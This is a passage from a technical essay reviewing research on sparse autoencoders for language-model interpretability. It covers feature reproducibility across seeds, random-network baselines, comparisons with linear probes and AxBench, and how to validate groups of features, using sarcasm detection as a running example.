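"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 768 to 98,304 units on GPT-2 Small and moving units from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the unit had added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which was then counted twice. Units whose cosine similarity to every unit in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 units in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were below that threshold. One of them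 was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE had no similar unit.

Researchers tested whether features break down further by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE approximated each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304. For example, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o mini was then given the labels of a feature's parts and asked to pick the original feature's label from five options. It picked correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing.

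Large SAEs learn combinations because they are trained to keep few units active. An SAE could represent three colours and three shapes with six units, but two would be active for each coloured shape. With nine units, one for each combination, only one would have to be active. Sonnet's feature for sarcastic praise comes from an SAE with 34 million units and could be a similar combination, perhaps of praise, hostility and remarks about intelligence. If so, the model might have no separate direction for sarcasm, even if the feature's label were accurate. Leask and colleagues studied only two small models and far smaller SAEs, so their results don't establish this for Sonnet.

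Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their initial weights. They matched each feature with its best counterpart in the other SAE and counted it as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 units, trained on the small research model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two with 131,000 units, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of features still appeared in only one.

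A feature with no counterpart in other SAEs can still have a good label. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. But on average, features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better-scoring labels. The proportion of shared features also depends on the SAE design. SAEs with the older kind of sparsity penalty shared more features than those that keep only the K largest feature strengths, and earlier studies of small SAEs for GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of features in common.

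The unshared features may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. Features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The others had little individual effect and responded mainly to rare surface forms. Yet groups of these unstable features covered much the same low-dimensional part of the activation space in each SAE, so they were not pure noise. The SAEs divided that part into features differently.

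Retraining a sparse autoencoder with a few new seeds is a useful early check on a proposed sarcasm feature. If the feature never reappears, it is more likely to respond only to a particular phrase. Reappearing would not prove that it represents sarcasm, because a feature for a common phrase can also reappear.

### Labels from networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models after replacing each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a model judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, labels for the random network scored about as well as those for the trained one. The trained network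 had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

One possible explanation is that a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find features for individual words. In one randomised model, a feature that was simply active on the token "Stark" had the label "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Its top-activating examples were Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

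Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but stayed low in random networks. Researchers could easily measure this for a candidate sarcasm feature. A feature active on many different words in sarcastic remarks is less likely to be responding only to particular words, though it could still be responding to complaints rather than sarcasm.

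*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Besides label quality, it tested how well the single best SAE feature, or the best five, could classify texts by properties such as sentiment or topic. Another test changed one fact about a city, such as its country, by editing SAE features, and checked that other facts stayed the same. These are results for one SAE design in the middle of Gemma 2 2B:

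| | Fully trained | Directions kept near their random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Classification, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Classification, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper overstates its conclusion that random baselines match trained SAEs. It compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure. The baseline that matched it at editing facts was only partly random, since its directions needed a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with their starting points, which left up to 36 per cent of their squared length unconstrained. Across models and layers, trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature classification and 20 of 30 on editing. Still, the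 small gap in classification is a problem for anyone who finds a "sarcasm feature" by searching for the one that best separates sarcastic texts from others, because the best of tens of thousands of random directions will often do fairly well.

Another experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. Sarcasm and most kinds of bug are rare in general text, so an SAE could miss their directions even if the model had them.

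The label "instances of irony or sarcasm" on the Gemma feature in Neuronpedia is therefore weak evidence. Even a high score for the label would not show that the model had learned anything about irony, that the feature would reappear in another SAE, or that the model used it. Researchers could present such labels more fairly by also running the whole procedure on a randomised copy of the model and reporting how often it produces an equally convincing sarcasm feature.

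### Probes, prompts and averages

These problems might matter less if SAE features were better detectors than the alternatives. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they took activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token, picked the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared this with five standard methods that used the activations directly, including a linear probe.

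The study tested whether SAE classifiers add anything to the standard methods. For each task, it selected the method that did best on validation data, first from the standard methods alone and then with SAE classifiers included. SAE classifiers were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average performance on the test data. They also gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were few, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

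SAE classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of tasks when both methods used only the last token. Taking each SAE feature's highest strength anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6 per cent, but the baseline still used only a single token. When the baseline could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

One feature responded to the English words "living room" rather than the idea of a living room. It detected the phrase almost perfectly in English texts, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature was inactive on the French phrase.

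SAEs did have one possible advantage on a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. A single SAE feature often disagreed with the labels, and many of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was right more often than a linear probe, which makes sense because it had not been trained on the faulty labels. But part of this advantage is automatic, since any classifier that agrees less with the original labels will do better on the sentences where they are wrong. A linear probe also helped find the errors. The result could matter for sarcasm, where annotators often disagree, but none of the 113 tasks was about sarcasm, hedging or bugs.

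*AxBench* compared methods for both detecting and steering concepts. It took 500 concepts from the labels of published SAE features for each of four layers, two in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. For each concept, the supervised methods trained on 144 texts written by a language model, half of which contained the concept. The test set included texts that used a related word in a different sense, which catches detectors that respond to words alone. To score steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the user's request and for fluency. The benchmark took the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer that never mentioned the concept scored zero.

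The difference of means was among the best methods for detection. Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features were not competitive at either task. Peng and colleagues count four methods that beat SAE features at detection, including logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

The comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage because the test texts match a feature's label, which may be wrong. A feature labelled "sarcasm" that actually detects complaints will fail, even if it detects complaints perfectly. However, anyone who picks a feature by its label has the same problem. The supervised methods also received examples of the concept they had to detect, whereas the SAE features were learned before anyone had chosen a concept.

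### Finding what nobody thought to label

Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern the wrong task. In both comparisons, researchers begin with a concept and look for a way to detect or produce it. In other work, researchers are trying to discover the concept. For example, they might use SAE features to suggest what makes people click on a headline, including properties that nobody had listed in advance. A linear probe can't do this, because it needs labelled examples of a property that has already been chosen. Peng and colleagues also give a reason to expect SAEs to do worse at detection. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier that uses only the SAE features has less information available.

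Sarcasm, uncertainty and bugs are already named concepts, so this argument doesn't support using an SAE to detect them. Sparse features help most with uncertainty, because labeling answers as right or wrong doesn't show which internal states lead a model to answer or decline. Features suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default and that features for familiar names suppress this response. A probe trained to predict wrong answers would not have suggested that mechanism. Peng and colleagues include "Can't answer" in their examples of concepts found through sparse features.

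An SAE might reveal kinds of sarcasm that existing datasets leave out, such as mock praise of a particular person. Researchers could then collect examples of each kind and train a probe on them. SAEs help least with bugs, because running a program's tests already provides labels, though an SAE could still suggest which types of fault a model treats alike. In all three cases, a discovered feature is a hypothesis to test. One SAE will miss some features, so it makes sense to search several trained with different seeds.

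### Groups of features

A property might instead be spread over several features. Feature splitting and absorption would cause this even if the model had a single direction for the property. The model might also have no single direction for it, as the conflicting probes for rhetorical questions suggest.

Irony shows why a group could succeed where any one feature must fail. In the earlier example, with w for the wording and s for the speaker's attitude, no single feature could detect both the sarcastic "Great, it's broken again" and the affectionate "This soup is awful". Two features can:

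ReLU(w − s − 1) and ReLU(s − w − 1)

The first feature is active only on the sarcastic remark, and the second only on the affectionate insult. Neither is active on the two sincere remarks. A rule that calls a remark ironic if either feature is active would therefore classify all four remarks correctly.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* objects to replacing single features with groups. Researchers label, steer and ablate features one at a time, and if only groups are meaningful, those labels and experiments lose much of their point. Groups are also easier to fit to any dataset. In the table above, going from one feature to five raised the classification score by 13 points for the trained SAE and by about 10 for the SAE with fixed random directions. A larger group's higher score is therefore little evidence that its features belong together.

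To validate a group of sarcasm features, researchers could choose its members and the rule for combining them on one collection of texts, then test the group unchanged on new sources, with and without each suspected cue. They would report its sensitivity separately for mock praise, deadpan remarks and other kinds of sarcasm. They should also count false alarms for the whole group, because if 20 features are each wrongly active on 0.5 per cent of sincere remarks, a rule that requires only one active feature could be wrong on as many as 10 per cent. To see whether the group is worth having, they could compare it with a group chosen in the same way from a partly random SAE and with a linear probe trained on the same texts. A probe that does equally well would be the simpler detector, though the group might still help show which kinds of sarcasm the model distinguishes.

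Researchers should ablate the whole group at once, since its members may compensate for one another, and then repeat the ablation with a different member left intact each time to see which ones matter. They should compare the results with those from ablating other groups of real features that are active about as often and as strongly. For a sarcasm group, they could use the earlier test with the colleague who arrives an hour late.

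The last check is to train another SAE with a new seed and repeat the selection. The new group may contain different features, so requiring one-to-one matches would be too strict. Following Gerasimov and colleagues, researchers could measure how much of each new direction lies within the space spanned by the old group, and whether the two groups are active on the same remarks. Groups of the same size chosen for an unrelated property would show how much overlap to expect by chance.
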